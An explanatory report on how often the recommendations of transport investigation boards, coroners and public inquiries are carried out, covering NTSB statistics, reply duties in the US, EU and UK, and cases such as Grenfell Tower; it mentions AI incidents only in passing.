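# Why accident investigation recommendations go unimplemented, and what that predicts for learning from AI incidents

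## What is a safety recommendation, and who has to answer it?

A safety recommendation is a proposal for action that investigators make after an accident to prevent similar ones. They may recommend that a regulator change a rule, a manufacturer alter a part, or an airline train its crews differently. They usually cannot make anyone comply, but they can often demand an answer, depending on the country, the kind of investigator and who receives the recommendation.

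Aviation has the most exact vocabulary for classifying these events. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010), which governs air accident investigation, defines an accident as an event in which someone dies or is seriously injured, the aircraft sustains damage that would normally need a major repair, or the aircraft goes missing. An incident is any other event that affects or could affect the safety of operation. A serious incident is one whose circumstances show that an accident was highly probable. The regulation's annex gives examples such as a near collision that forces a pilot to manoeuvre, a take-off from a closed runway, and a fuel level so low that the pilot has to declare an emergency. Most people would call these near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. By extension, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or, on broader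 definitions, nearly causes it.

Three kinds of investigator matter here. An investigation board is a permanent public body that finds the causes of accidents without assigning legal blame. The best known is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which has issued over 15,800 recommendations since 1967, according to its *Safety Recommendations*. A public inquiry is temporary. UK Parliament's *Failing to follow up on public inquiry recommendations risks avoidable mistakes* (2024) defines it as a major investigation into an event of public concern, convened by a government minister, and counts 18 under way in the UK that year. In England and Wales, a coroner is a judicial officer who investigates individual deaths, mainly violent, unnatural or unexplained ones.

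A recommendation's addressee is the organisation asked to act on it. Closure is the decision to stop tracking the recommendation, whether or not anyone has acted on it.

### Why boards recommend and do not order

Boards are separate from regulators because accident investigations often have to examine the regulator's own conduct. *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations* (Roggow, 2025) found that 131 of the 187 aviation recommendations the NTSB issued from 2015 to 2019 went to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency that writes and enforces American aviation rules. An investigator employed by the FAA would often have had to criticise their own employer. The NTSB began in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, and Congress separated it from the department with a 1974 law. European law also requires independent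 investigators, to avoid conflicts of interest, and its definition of a "person involved" in an accident includes the staff of the national aviation authority, along with the crew and the people who built and maintained the aircraft.

Investigations are kept separate from the courts for a different reason, which is to encourage people to talk to investigators. A mechanic who expects to be prosecuted has good reason to say nothing. So the EU regulation bars the use of witness statements and cockpit voice recordings for purposes other than safety investigation, requires reports to protect the anonymity of those involved, and provides that a recommendation never creates a presumption of blame or liability. A court or another competent authority can still release the records if it decides that the benefits outweigh the damage to this and future investigations.

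Boards recommend changes rather than order them in large part because they need to stay independent. A board with the power to write binding rules would be a second regulator, and it would eventually have to investigate an accident that happened under its own rules. An order would also look much more like a verdict than a recommendation does. Someone also has to weigh the costs of a change, and boards are not necessarily set up to do that. The NTSB said on a web page archived in 2008 that it did no formal studies of the costs and benefits of its recommendations.

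Investigators are therefore left with persuasion. In *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, the NTSB tells addressees, "We can only make recommendations and advocate for their prompt enactment." A 2008 working paper for a meeting of ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, concluded that a recommendation needs strong evidence and a persuasive analysis behind it. The paper also acknowledged that a correction can be expensive, and that the addressee may fear it will prove, some years later, to have done very little good.

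### Who has to reply

In the United States, the legal duty to reply is strict but narrow. Section 1135 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Transportation to give the NTSB a formal written response within 90 days of receiving a recommendation. The Secretary must say whether they intend to adopt all of the recommendation, adopt part of it or refuse it, and must include a proposed timetable for anything adopted and detailed reasons for any refusal. The board must then publish both the recommendation and the response in a free public database. For recommendations about airlines, the Secretary must also send Congress an annual report that lists refusals and unfinished work and explains any missed deadlines.

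But the section binds only the Secretary, though a separate provision holds federal pipeline-safety officials to the same rules. Aircraft manufacturers, airlines, trade unions and state governments also receive NTSB recommendations, but section 1135 does not oblige them to answer. Accordingly, the first tip in the board's guide for addressees is "Please respond." The board asks for a reply within 90 days, or 30 if the recommendation is urgent, and for an update at least once a year after that.

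The European duty is broader. Article 18 of the EU regulation (text on EUR-Lex) applies to any addressee, including private companies. The addressee must acknowledge the recommendation and, within 90 days, report what it has done or is considering and how long the work will take, or explain why it plans to do nothing. The investigators then have 60 days to tell the addressee whether they find the reply adequate, and they must justify any disagreement with a decision to do nothing. Member states must set penalties for breaches of the regulation, which include failing to reply. But as aviationreporting.eu's *Safety Recommendations* explains, the addressee has no legal obligation to act, so it can comply with Article 18 by declining the recommendation and giving its reasons.

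Coroners are a slightly odd case, because what they write is not, strictly speaking, a recommendation. If an investigation reveals a risk of further deaths, and the coroner believes that somebody should act on it, the coroner must send that person or organisation a "prevention of future deaths" report. The guidance for coroners in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Reports to prevent future deaths (PFDs)* tells them to identify the concern and leave the remedy to the recipient. (It also lets them consider beforehand whether there is any realistic prospect that the recipient will act, so some hopeless cases may never produce a report at all.)

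The recipient then has 56 days to reply, though the coroner can extend the deadline. Under Regulation 29, in the part of the coroners' regulations headed *Action to prevent other deaths*, the reply must either detail the action taken or proposed, with a timetable, or explain why the recipient proposes none. In April 2026 the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary gave recipients an optional reply form, the *Regulation 29 Response Template* (2026).

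Very little happens if the recipient doesn't reply. The coroner's role ends when the report goes out, and according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, a coroner who chased a missing reply or asked for more detail in a vague one would be exceeding their powers. The coroner may write to the bereaved family to explain, in neutral terms, that the recipient has broken the law. The judiciary also periodically publishes a list of recipients who failed to reply on time.

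UK public inquiries are far larger and more expensive than inquests, but they have less power to get a reply to their recommendations. Under sections 24 to 26 of the *Inquiries Act 2005*, the chair must deliver a report to the minister, the report must be published in full unless there are specified grounds for withholding something, and the minister must lay it before Parliament. These sections don't require anyone to reply to the recommendations. In September 2024, a House of Lords committee complained that the government need not act on an inquiry's recommendations or give reasons for rejecting them, in a release carried by WiredGov as *Parliamentary Committees and Public Enquiries*. The inquiry can't pursue the matter either, because it ceases to exist as soon as it reports.

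The committee wanted the government to publish a response within three months, with reasons for every refusal. An earlier Lords committee had asked for the same thing in 2014. In the UK government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report* (2025), ministers "partially accepted" the idea. They argued that designing and costing policy can take longer than three months, promised guidance, and would not commit to legislation at that time. By then the committee no longer existed, and it had asked another committee to monitor its recommendations. Civil Service World's *Duty of candour* (2026) reports that MPs sent a bill to the House of Lords in July 2026 that would oblige officials to act with "transparency and frankness". Such candour is valuable to an inquiry, but it is different from responding to the inquiry's recommendations.

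### What "open" and "closed" mean

The NTSB keeps a public record of what became of each recommendation, and much of the research on follow-up depends on the labels in that record. The definitions below come from the NTSB page archived in 2008. Roggow's counts, through January 2025, still use the same main categories. Only a board vote can close a recommendation.

| Status label | Plain meaning |
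|---|---|
| Open—Await Response | The board has no reply yet. Every recommendation starts here. |
| Open—Response Received | A reply has arrived, but the board members have not yet approved the staff's assessment of it. |
| Open—Acceptable Response | The addressee plans to do what the board asked and has not finished. |
| Open—Acceptable Alternate Response | The addressee plans something different that would meet the same objective. |
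| Open—Unacceptable Response | The addressee disagrees, proposes an alternative that the board rejects, or is moving too slowly. The board is still pressing. |
| Closed—Exceeds Recommended Action | The addressee did more than the board asked. |
| Closed—Acceptable Action | The addressee did what the board asked. |
| Closed—Acceptable Alternate Action | The addressee did something else that meets the objective. |
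| Closed—Unacceptable Action | The addressee still disagrees and the board sees no point in arguing further, or the time allowed has run out. |
| Closed—Unacceptable Action/No Response Received | The addressee never replied. |
| Closed—Reconsidered | The addressee convinced the board that the idea was a bad one, was already complying, or was the wrong organisation to ask. |
| Closed—No Longer Applicable | Events overtook the recommendation; the company went out of business, for example. |
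| Closed—Superseded | A newer recommendation took over its contents. Variants of this label record whether the response up to then was acceptable. |

So "closed" recommendations include some that were carried out and some that were abandoned, and "open" ones can be either refused or partly complete. Some labels are hard to count as either success or failure. In Roggow's sample, "reconsidered" typically meant that the addressee had fixed the problem in the weeks before the board formally issued the recommendation. That is about as good an outcome as a board could want, yet "reconsidered" is not listed among the acceptable actions. Any percentage of recommendations "accepted" depends on how such cases are counted.

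### One recommendation from start to finish

The NTSB can issue recommendations at any point in an investigation, and it marks them urgent when it sees a danger of imminent loss from a similar accident. In March 2018, a sightseeing helicopter flying with its doors open so that passengers could take photographs came down in New York's East River, and five passengers drowned in their harnesses. In urgent recommendation A-18-012, the NTSB asked the FAA to prohibit commercial open-door passenger flights that used harnesses, unless passengers could release the harness quickly, with minimal difficulty and without having to cut or force their way out.

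The FAA issued the prohibition three days later, but the NTSB closed the recommendation only after 129 days, by Roggow's count. Closure requires a reply, a staff assessment and a board vote, which can come well after the fix. The only other urgent recommendation in the sample concerned potentially unsafe wiring in a type of Piper aeroplane. The board closed it after 107 days, more than two months after the FAA had ordered the work. For cases like these, time to closure is a poor measure of how long the danger lasted.

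Neither case is typical. The NTSB follows most recommendations for several years before it closes them. A-18-012 also had a single addressee with the legal power to ban the flights, so the request and the result were easy to check.

### Accepted, done, effective

A board's files are much better evidence for whether some things happened after a recommendation than others. People often assume that a recommendation the addressee accepted was carried out, and that one carried out lowered the risk. In Europe, an "adequate" rating applies only to the reply, according to aviationreporting.eu, and even a closed recommendation may not have been fully carried out. No label records whether the action worked, but the NTSB's labels at least distinguish a plan (Open—Acceptable Response) from a finished action (Closed—Acceptable Action).

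A more ordinary case than the helicopter ban shows the difference. In September 2022 a DHC-3 Otter seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay, Washington, killing the pilot and all nine passengers. Investigators found that a lock ring was missing from the mechanism that sets the angle of the horizontal stabilizer, part of the tail. Without the ring, the mechanism had unscrewed in flight. The NTSB made several recommendations, and the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada, rewrote its maintenance manual to require a new ring whenever mechanics repair or dismantle the part. It also clarified the assembly instructions and warned operators about unapproved seals. In April 2026 the NTSB closed the three recommendations concerned, which the manufacturer had accepted and carried out. Whether they work depends on how mechanics use the new manual, in hangars that neither the manufacturer nor the NTSB controls.

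## How often do transport investigation boards get what they ask for?

The NTSB can't order anyone to act on its recommendations, but addressees have carried out most of them. According to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, they have taken the recommended action for 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations that the board has closed. That rate leaves out those still open. The same successes come to roughly 70% of the more than 15,700 the board had issued by then.

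The aviation news outlet AIN reported in *NTSB: Lowest Number of 'Open' Recommendations* (2007) that 82% of the roughly 12,100 recommendations the NTSB had issued up to then had been implemented. That total includes 989 recommendations that were still open.

The board's older figures for the US Coast Guard suggest how it used to calculate the acceptance rate. The Coast Guard had received 1,237 recommendations, of which the board had closed 793 after acceptable action and 304 as unacceptable. The Coast Guard had therefore carried out 64% of all the recommendations, or 66% of the closed ones, but its official acceptance rate was 72.57%. That figure results from counting 22 open recommendations with an acceptable plan as successes and 4 open ones with an unacceptable response as failures, and leaving out the rest (those that the board had reconsidered, superseded or found no longer applicable,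 and those still awaiting a reply). Counting plans as successes made almost no difference for the Coast Guard, which had few open recommendations, but it would raise the rate of an addressee with many plans and few results. The wording in the 2025 report covers only closed recommendations and completed action, so the board may have changed its method since.

The NTSB's acceptance rate barely changes from year to year, however it is calculated. *Safety Recommendations Statistical Information* (2009) lists the rate for every year from 1988 to 2008. It stays between 80.5% and 82.5%, and never changes by more than 0.4 percentage points from one year to the next. The figures are probably running totals since 1967, which would explain why they change so little. If addressees had refused every recommendation that the board closed in 2025, the long-run rate would have dropped by less than one percentage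 point. The 82% figure is therefore a reasonable description of half a century, but it is close to useless for judging how often addressees accept recommendations now.

For 2025 alone, the NTSB's web page on its recommendations, updated in August 2026, lists 131 issued, 67 closed as acceptable and 9 closed as unacceptable. The annual report also lists 131 issued, but gives 113 acceptable closures and 12 unacceptable ones. Both sources describe the same rule of counting one closure per recipient, so the rule doesn't explain the gap. The share of closures that were acceptable is about the same in both, at 88% on the web page and 90% in the annual report.

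Closure usually takes years, so most of the recommendations closed in 2025 were probably older ones. The board also counts each recipient separately when it records closures, and counted that way the 131 recommendations become 302. Dividing 67 by 131 therefore doesn't show that addressees did half of what the board asked. The annual report does show that 2025 was a slow year, with 113 acceptable closures compared with an average of 188 a year from 2021 to 2025.

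### One set of recommendations, four rates

Roggow studied 187 aviation recommendations from 2015 to 2019, a set small enough to show how the choice of denominator changes the implementation rate. Most came from accident and incident investigations, but 27 came from a study of pilots' weather reports and a forum on flight-data technology.

By 31 January 2025 the board had closed 80 recommendations after acceptable action. The addressee had done what the board asked in 68 of these, something equivalent in 11, and more than it asked in one. The board had closed another 29 as unacceptable. It had closed 9 for other reasons, 4 because it had reconsidered them and 5 because the addressee no longer existed. The remaining 69 were open. The board had accepted the addressee's plan for 55 of these, but not the response to the other 14.

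| Question | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| How much of what the board asked for had addressees done by January 2025? | 80 of 187 issued | 43% |
| How many of the board's closed files ended in acceptable action? | 80 of 118 closed | 68% |
| When the board closed a file with a verdict, how often was the verdict favourable? | 80 of 109 closed as acceptable or unacceptable | 73% |
| How often was the board content with the addressee's latest action or plan? | 135 of 178 with a rating, open or closed | 76% |

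By early 2025, 43% of the requested changes were in place, and that share will probably rise. If addressees complete the 55 plans that the board approves of and none of the other 14, they will have carried out 72% of all issued recommendations. If they complete all 69, the share will reach 80%.

The 68% is less useful because its denominator includes nine cases in which nobody refused the recommendation. Dropping them gives 73%, which is the best guide to how disputes and negotiations ended. But it leaves out the 69 recommendations that were still open, and those may turn out differently. The 76% follows the old Coast Guard method and measures agreement more than action, because 55 of the 135 recommendations it counts as successes were still only plans.

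The 73% is the closest equivalent to the NTSB's 82%, unless the board still calculates its figure the way it used to, in which case the 76% is closer. Either way, recent aviation recommendations seem to be doing somewhat worse than the long-run average for all transport. The gap could narrow, since more than a third of the sample was unresolved.

None of these rates accounts for delay. Roggow split the 118 closed recommendations into three nearly equal groups by how long they took to close. The quickest third closed within 958 days (about two years and seven months), the middle third within 1,766 days (nearly five years), and the slowest third within 2,836 days (nearly eight years).

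Even these times understate the delay, because they exclude the 69 recommendations that had not closed, all of them more than five years old. Including those, only 79 of the 187 recommendations (42%) had closed within 1,766 days, so the median recommendation stayed open for more than four years and nine months. In one of the slow cases, the board asked the FAA to require charter and commuter operators to run safety management systems, which are formal programmes for finding and controlling hazards. The board repeated the request seven times before closing the recommendation in August 2024, following a new FAA rule. An acceptance rate counts that outcome the same as a fix made within a week.

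The study's limits mostly affect its other results. An outside accident investigator reviewed the categories beforehand, but Roggow classified all 187 recommendations alone, did not measure how consistent the classification was, and ran no statistical tests. This is reason for caution about the findings that 57% of the recommendations dealt with company, management, staffing or regulatory matters, and that these were relatively more common among the unacceptable cases. The same caution applies to the analysis of letters between the board and the recipients of its recommendations. The tone of the letters stayed slightly positive overall, however long the exchange lasted, though letters about unacceptable cases contained about twice as much very negative language.

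The status counts are more reliable because they come straight from the NTSB's public database. Roggow did find errors in that database, where a field meant to flag proposed new rules often read "no" when the correspondence showed otherwise. But each status follows a board vote or a logged reply, and there is no particular reason to think that staff enter the statuses as carelessly.

### The FAA since 2000, and five out of 81

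Journalists have found worse results in their own counts from the same database. *Up in the Air*, by Featherston, Sterman and colleagues, reported an analysis by the television news team InvestigateTV and the Arnolt Center for Investigative Journalism at Indiana University. The two groups found that the NTSB had issued 1,752 aviation recommendations since 2000, including 1,396 to the FAA. The board had closed nearly 25% of those sent to the FAA as unacceptable or replaced them with newer recommendations after another crash.

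The 25% is a share of all recommendations sent to the FAA, including 187 that were still open (Roggow's sample is the same size by coincidence), so the FAA did not necessarily carry out the other 75%. Excluding the open recommendations leaves about 62%, and some of those will be ones that the board reconsidered or that no longer applied. Among closed recommendations only, the unacceptable and superseded share rises to about 29%.

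However, "superseded" does not always mean failure, since the addressee may have been cooperating until the newer recommendation arrived. The 25% is therefore best read as an upper estimate of outright failure at the FAA. It is well above the 16% of Roggow's sample that the board had closed as unacceptable. Age probably explains part of the difference, since a recommendation from 2003 has had far more time to fail than one from 2018. The FAA told the journalists that it "agrees with the vast majority" of the board's recommendations, which is consistent with these figures because agreeing to a change takes much less time than making it.

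The lowest reported figure is for railways. Murphy, Parsley and colleagues (2025), at the University of Maryland's Howard Center for Investigative Journalism, found that the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) had fully implemented five of the 81 recommendations the NTSB sent it from 2015 through 2024. That rate, 6%, was the lowest of any regulator in the Department of Transportation. Trains.com's *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) reported that the agency had "acted on just five". This goes further than the analysis, which found only that the FRA had fully implemented five.

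The Howard Center counted a recommendation as a success only if the board had closed it after acceptable action. It counted everything else against the FRA, including work in progress under a plan the board had accepted. The 81 also include recommendations from 2024, which were at most two years old at the time. By Roggow's figures, only about a fifth of aviation recommendations close within two years and seven months, whatever the verdict. The FRA said it had 102 open recommendations, some dating back to 1998, and was acting or planning to act on more than 70% of them.

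Counting only closed recommendations can make the same agency's record look perfect. According to the NTSB's annual report, the board closed five FRA recommendations as acceptable in 2025 and none as unacceptable. The method that produces 73% for Roggow's sample would give the FRA a success rate of 100%, even though 38 FRA recommendations were still open at the end of the year with responses that the board rated unacceptable.

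Those 38 are probably more informative than either percentage. They suggest that the board was dissatisfied with the FRA's response to a little over a third of its 102 open recommendations. The FRA's statement that it planned no immediate action on just under 30% implies a similar share. The agency and its critics therefore disagree less about how much the FRA refuses than about how long it takes to deal with the rest. Harsh counting doesn't fully explain the FRA's low ranking, because the Howard Center applied the same test to every regulator in the department and the FRA came last. Roggow's sample is older on average, which explains some of the gap between 6% and 43%, but probably not all of it.

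### Canada and Britain

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada (TSB) publishes a rate two points higher than the NTSB's, even though it uses a stricter calculation. Its annual review reported that 84% of responses since 1990 had earned its top rating, "Fully Satisfactory" (TSB, 2026). The board's chair, Yoan Marier, told a parliamentary committee that this meant about 84% of the 630 recommendations the board had issued (transcript on openparliament.ca). Open recommendations therefore lower the Canadian rate, whereas the American rate excludes them.

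The two boards also define success differently. The NTSB considers whether the addressee did what it recommended or met the same objective another way. Under the TSB's *Assessment rating guide*, a response is Fully Satisfactory only if the action taken will substantially reduce or eliminate the underlying safety problem. The TSB closes a recommendation only when the problem is fixed or the remaining risk is fairly low. If risk remains but further pressure looks pointless, the TSB labels the recommendation "dormant" and can revive it later, whereas the NTSB would close it as unacceptable.

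This doesn't necessarily mean that Canadian regulators are more responsive than American ones. The TSB has issued about 18 recommendations a year, while the NTSB has averaged roughly 270 a year over its history. Canada has a smaller transport system, but a board that makes so few recommendations can also save them for its strongest cases and pursue each one for decades.

Like the American rate, the 84% is cumulative, so it may not show a recent drop. In the year to March 2025, the TSB assessed 66 outstanding recommendations and closed nine as Fully Satisfactory (TSB, 2025). The following year it assessed 57 and closed one, about keeping pilots proficient at instrument flying. It had 78 outstanding when it published its 2026 review.

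Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) reports only on recent recommendations, so its figures are lower and more current. According to its *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), of the 219 recommendations it made from 2021 to 2025, 56% were closed, 30% were open, 13% were awaiting a response, and under 1% had received an insufficient response. For the period one year earlier, 2020 to 2024, the closed share was 68%, or 12 points higher. Two boards could easily differ by that much just because they count over different periods.

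"Closed" is also a weaker standard in this system. The safety regulator, not the investigators who wrote them, decides whether to close most British rail recommendations. It can close a recommendation once the organisation concerned has considered it and shown either that it acted or that it was justified in not acting. A refusal that the regulator accepts as justified therefore counts towards the 56%.

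One such case followed a collision between two passenger trains at Salisbury Tunnel Junction. The RAIB asked Network Rail, which runs the track, to review its decision not to apply a newer design rule for automatic braking equipment to existing signals. Network Rail concluded that a network-wide programme would not be reasonably practicable, and said it would apply the rule when the opportunity arose, usually during wider renewal work. The regulator obtained the cost-benefit evidence for this conclusion and closed the recommendation. The RAIB accepted that Network Rail had done something substantive, but recorded that it was still concerned about the underlying risk.

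The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) changed what "closed" means for recommendations issued from 2019 onward. According to its guide *What is a Safety Recommendation?* (2018), closing an earlier recommendation generally meant only that the branch expected no further reply. Closing a later one means that the planned actions are complete. But the branch also closes a recommendation if the addressee plans no action, after rating the response "not adequate". A closure rate that covers recommendations from both periods would mix several different outcomes.

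A fair comparison between countries would follow recommendations issued in the same year for the same number of years, and calculate the share of all of them that led to completed action. No published national rate is calculated this way. Even this comparison would be imperfect, because boards differ in which problems they turn into recommendations. The AAIB prefers to raise a problem during the investigation, and if the organisation fixes it before the report comes out, the AAIB issues no recommendation. In 2025 it made 9 recommendations and recorded 97 significant safety actions that industry took as a direct result of its investigations (AAIB, 2026). The NTSB made 131 recommendations that year and recorded 356 safety actions. Acceptance rates don't include these early fixes. A board that is good at getting quick agreement will therefore issue fewer recommendations, mostly for the hardest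 requests, and may well have a lower acceptance rate than a board that makes every request a formal recommendation.

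## How often are the recommendations of public inquiries and coroners carried out?

Nobody knows what share of public inquiry recommendations UK governments have carried out. The NTSB keeps a public file on every recommendation, so people can debate which recommendations to count when calculating its implementation rate. For most inquiry recommendations, according to the Institute for Government's *Parliament must help public inquiries deliver change*, there is no good account of what happened next. The known failures were found by chance in a later inquiry or inquest. Partial counts from Britain and elsewhere range from 14% to more than 85%. Much of that spread comes from differences in who did the counting and what they accepted as done.

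The House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee, which examined the problem in 2024, called any failure to implement recommendations, particularly accepted ones, "inexcusable" (summary published by UK Parliament). It also found no systematic way to monitor what a government does after it accepts a recommendation. Parliament's select committees could do this, but Lord Aberdare, a member of the Lords committee, told the House in April 2025 that they had reviewed implementation for only six of 68 inquiries since 1990 (Parallel Parliament, *Public Inquiries*, 2025).

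The 9% figure measures how often Parliament reviewed what happened after an inquiry, not how often governments carried out the recommendations. Governments might have carried out everything the other 62 inquiries recommended without a parliamentary review to show it. The figure also comes from research the Institute for Government published in 2017, so it misses recent work. For example, the House of Commons' *Oral evidence* (2026) shows that by June 2026 a Commons committee was taking evidence on the Infected Blood Inquiry's recommendations.

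The government has also been slow to act on the Lords committee's own recommendations. In March 2026, eighteen months after the report, a peer asked for an update. The minister replied that a handbook for people who run inquiries would come out "in due course" (Parallel Parliament, *Public Inquiries*, 2026).

### Thirty health inquiries

The most useful British count covers only health care and safeguarding. It is based on work by the Thirlwall Inquiry into events at the Countess of Chester Hospital, where the nurse Lucy Letby worked. According to the inquiry's *30 Inquiries in 30 years examined*, its chair, Lady Justice Thirlwall, wanted to know what earlier inquiries had recommended, whether anyone had implemented it and what difference it had made. Her legal team listed the recommendations of thirty inquiries and reviews in a table and searched for public evidence of what had happened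 to each one. A press count based on the table, carried by Patient Safety Learning, found that the NHS and government had adopted 302 of more than 1,400 recommendations, or just under 22%.

This figure is a minimum because of the team's method. The Thirlwall Inquiry (2024) explained that the lawyers coloured a cell green when they found evidence of implementation. They left it blank if the government had rejected the recommendation, if the work was unfinished, or if they could not find enough evidence either way. The cell would therefore be blank if a hospital had changed its procedures in the 1990s but published nothing about it.

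The most comparable transport figure is the 43% of Roggow's aviation recommendations that their recipients had completed by January 2025. Both this figure and Thirlwall's divide completed actions by everything the investigators asked for. But they don't show that aviation recommendations are carried out twice as often, because the NTSB knew the status of the other 57%, while an unknown number of Thirlwall's blank entries are for recommendations that were carried out.

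Some of the blanks do seem to reflect unfinished work. An expert panel commissioned by the Commons health committee reviewed recommendations the government had accepted from the inquiries into Mid Staffordshire and Morecambe Bay, two NHS trusts where patients had died after poor care. Nine or more years after the government accepted them, the panel rated overall progress as "requiring improvement", The Independent reported. The panel recognised that the pandemic may have slowed the work. This single grade can't be converted into a percentage, but missing paperwork alone would not explain it.

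In February, the Thirlwall Inquiry (2026) released a version of the table to which the Department of Health and Social Care and NHS England had added notes on implementation. These notes should fill some gaps in the public evidence, though they come from two of the bodies whose performance is in question.

### Bristol and Mid Staffordshire

The inquiry people most often cite as a missed chance concerned children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary between 1984 and 1995. Its 2001 report found that the hospital's systems and culture made open discussion and review difficult, and that there was confusion nationally about who was responsible for monitoring the quality of care. According to a Thirlwall Inquiry evidence document, the Bristol inquiry made 198 recommendations, and the government published its response in January 2002.

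A few years later, patients at Stafford Hospital, run by the Mid Staffordshire trust, suffered serious neglect. In 2013 a public inquiry made 290 recommendations, which echoed Bristol's proposals on patient-centred care and safety systems. Ireton (2025), in *Framing, Implementing, and Monitoring Public Inquiry Recommendations*, argued that fully implementing the Bristol proposals might have avoided many of the systemic failures at Mid Staffordshire. The Lords committee said only that it had heard the patient deaths "may have been less likely to occur".

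The evidence supports little more than the guarded version, because neither source traces a particular failure at Stafford to a Bristol recommendation that the government didn't carry out. The government had also acted on part of the problem. In 2004 it launched a new health inspectorate, the Healthcare Commission, under Ian Kennedy, who had chaired the Bristol inquiry. The Commission investigated Stafford's high death rates and published a damning report in 2009. So the national monitoring that Bristol had lacked existed by then and found the problem, but only after patients had suffered for years.

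The breadth of Bristol's proposals also makes the causal claim hard to test. More than a hundred NHS inquiries have followed the first, into Ely Hospital. Powell's *NHS Public Inquiries are Like Groundhog Day* found that most of them raised the same concerns, including inadequate leadership and poor communication. If most inquiries find poor communication, another such finding is weak evidence of whether anyone carried out an earlier recommendation to improve it.

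Narrower recommendations give clearer evidence of neglect. According to the Institute for Government, the inquiry into the 1987 King's Cross Underground fire called for better radio communication between transport and emergency workers, and the inquest into the London bombings of 7 July 2005 noted that nobody had implemented this. The inquiry into Harold Shipman, a doctor who murdered his patients, recommended changes to how doctors certify deaths, and the Mid Staffordshire inquiry had to repeat the recommendation. Medical examiners, who independently check causes of death, became a statutory requirement in England and Wales only in September 2024.

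Even when a recommendation was clearly neglected, that doesn't show that the neglect caused deaths. The coroner in the 7 July inquest concluded that, on the balance of probabilities, all the victims would have died however quickly the emergency services had reached them.

### Lakanal House and Grenfell Tower

The link between two London tower block fires is closer. In July 2009, six people died in a fire at Lakanal House. When the inquest ended in 2013, the coroner, Frances Kirkham, wrote to the government department responsible for housing and building rules. She asked it to clarify its fire safety guidance for builders, particularly on how fire spreads over outside walls. She also asked it to encourage landlords to consider adding sprinklers to existing towers, and to publish national guidance on when residents should stay in their flats or leave.

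The minister replied within two months and said the department expected to publish a new edition of the building guidance in 2016–17. It had not done so by 14 June 2017, when fire spread up the cladding of Grenfell Tower and killed 72 people. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, in September 2024, found that the department had shown no urgency about the coroner's request.

The Lords committee heard that Grenfell "might never have happened" if the government had made the changes recommended after Lakanal. This is a stronger case than Bristol because the connection doesn't depend on interpreting a general theme. The Lakanal coroner had identified the hazard that mattered at Grenfell and the document that needed rewriting, and had sent her request to the department that could rewrite it.

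But contractors finished recladding Grenfell in 2016, so new guidance would probably have come too late to affect the choice of cladding unless the department had worked much faster than it promised. The Grenfell inquiry also found that manufacturers had misled the market about how their products behaved in fire, and clearer guidance might not have been enough to overcome that. Sprinklers or better evacuation advice could have saved lives even with the same cladding. Prompt action on all the coroner's requests would probably have reduced the danger, but it is much less certain that it would have prevented the disaster.

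These pairs are a biased sample, because people noticed them only when a second disaster happened. A neglected recommendation attracts no attention if no disaster follows, and neither does one carried out in time to prevent a disaster. The pairs show that neglect happens and can be serious, but not how often it happens or how much it raises the risk on average.

### What coroners' response rates measure

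A statistic based on replies would count Lakanal as a success, because the department answered the coroner on time. Most of the available data on coroners in England and Wales is based on replies.

*Preventable Deaths Involving Medicines* (France and colleagues, 2023) covers 704 prevention of future deaths reports that coroners wrote between July 2013 and February 2022 about deaths involving medicines. These reports required 1,245 replies, since one report can go to several organisations. France and colleagues could not find 630 of the replies (51%) on the judiciary's website. This is a poor result, since replying is a legal duty and the easiest step in the process.

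The share of recipients who didn't reply to these reports may be lower than 51%, because some replies may never have reached the website. These reports concern deaths involving medicines, and the share may differ for deaths on roads or in prisons. Reply rates also don't measure whether organisations acted, since an organisation can fix a problem without replying, or send a careful reply and change nothing.

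Measuring implementation would require somebody other than the coroner to go back to the hospital, prison or landlord and check what had changed. Coroners' reports don't prescribe a remedy, so that person would first have to decide what counted as an adequate one. NTSB staff have an easier task when they check whether a manufacturer has rewritten a manual as the NTSB asked.

### Two national counts from abroad

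Australia's implementation rate looks far better than Britain's. The Royal Commission into Aboriginal Deaths in Custody made 339 recommendations in 1991. In 2018 the consultancy Deloitte reviewed them for the federal government and concluded that Australia's governments had fully implemented 64%, mostly implemented 14%, partly implemented 16% and not implemented 6%.

A group of academics disputed the review's method in a joint response published by the Australian National University. They objected that the review relied heavily on governments' accounts of their own work, and looked at what governments had done on paper without properly examining the results. One of the commission's most important recommendations was that governments write into law the principle that prison should be a last resort. Under the review's method, a government could receive full credit for passing such a law while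 continuing to imprison more people. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people made up about 14% of Australia's prisoners in 1991 and about 28% in 2018.

Deloitte may have classified that recommendation correctly despite the rise, because the commission had asked for the law that was passed, and imprisonment also depends on policing, bail, poverty and other factors. But the 78% figure measures official activity, and it probably overstates how much changed for people at risk of dying in custody.

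In Canada, the government and outside researchers have published very different figures on how many of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's recommendations have been carried out. The commission examined the country's residential schools for Indigenous children and issued 94 calls to action in 2015. It was not a typical public inquiry, because it came out of a legal settlement, but it was temporary and had no power to enforce its recommendations. The Yellowhead Institute, an Indigenous-led research centre in Toronto, counted 13 of the calls (14%) as complete by the end of 2023. At about that time, the federal government said that more than 85% of the calls it was wholly or partly responsible for were "completed or well underway".

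Both figures can be accurate, but a reader who saw only one would be badly misled. The government left out recommendations addressed only to others and counted unfinished work together with finished work, much as the NTSB's old method counted approved plans as successes.

### Why inquiries are harder to score than boards

An inquiry ends once it has reported, so it can't repeat a request for years as the NTSB can. The Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse had an unusually thorough system for tracking responses to its recommendations. According to Ireton, it required institutions to publish plans within six months of a recommendation, and could compel witness statements from those that did not respond. It kept a public database of the responses. It stopped tracking when it published its final report in October 2022, and issued a last progress report that December. Its chair, Alexis Jay,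 then proposed a small independent group to monitor progress, but the government did not respond.

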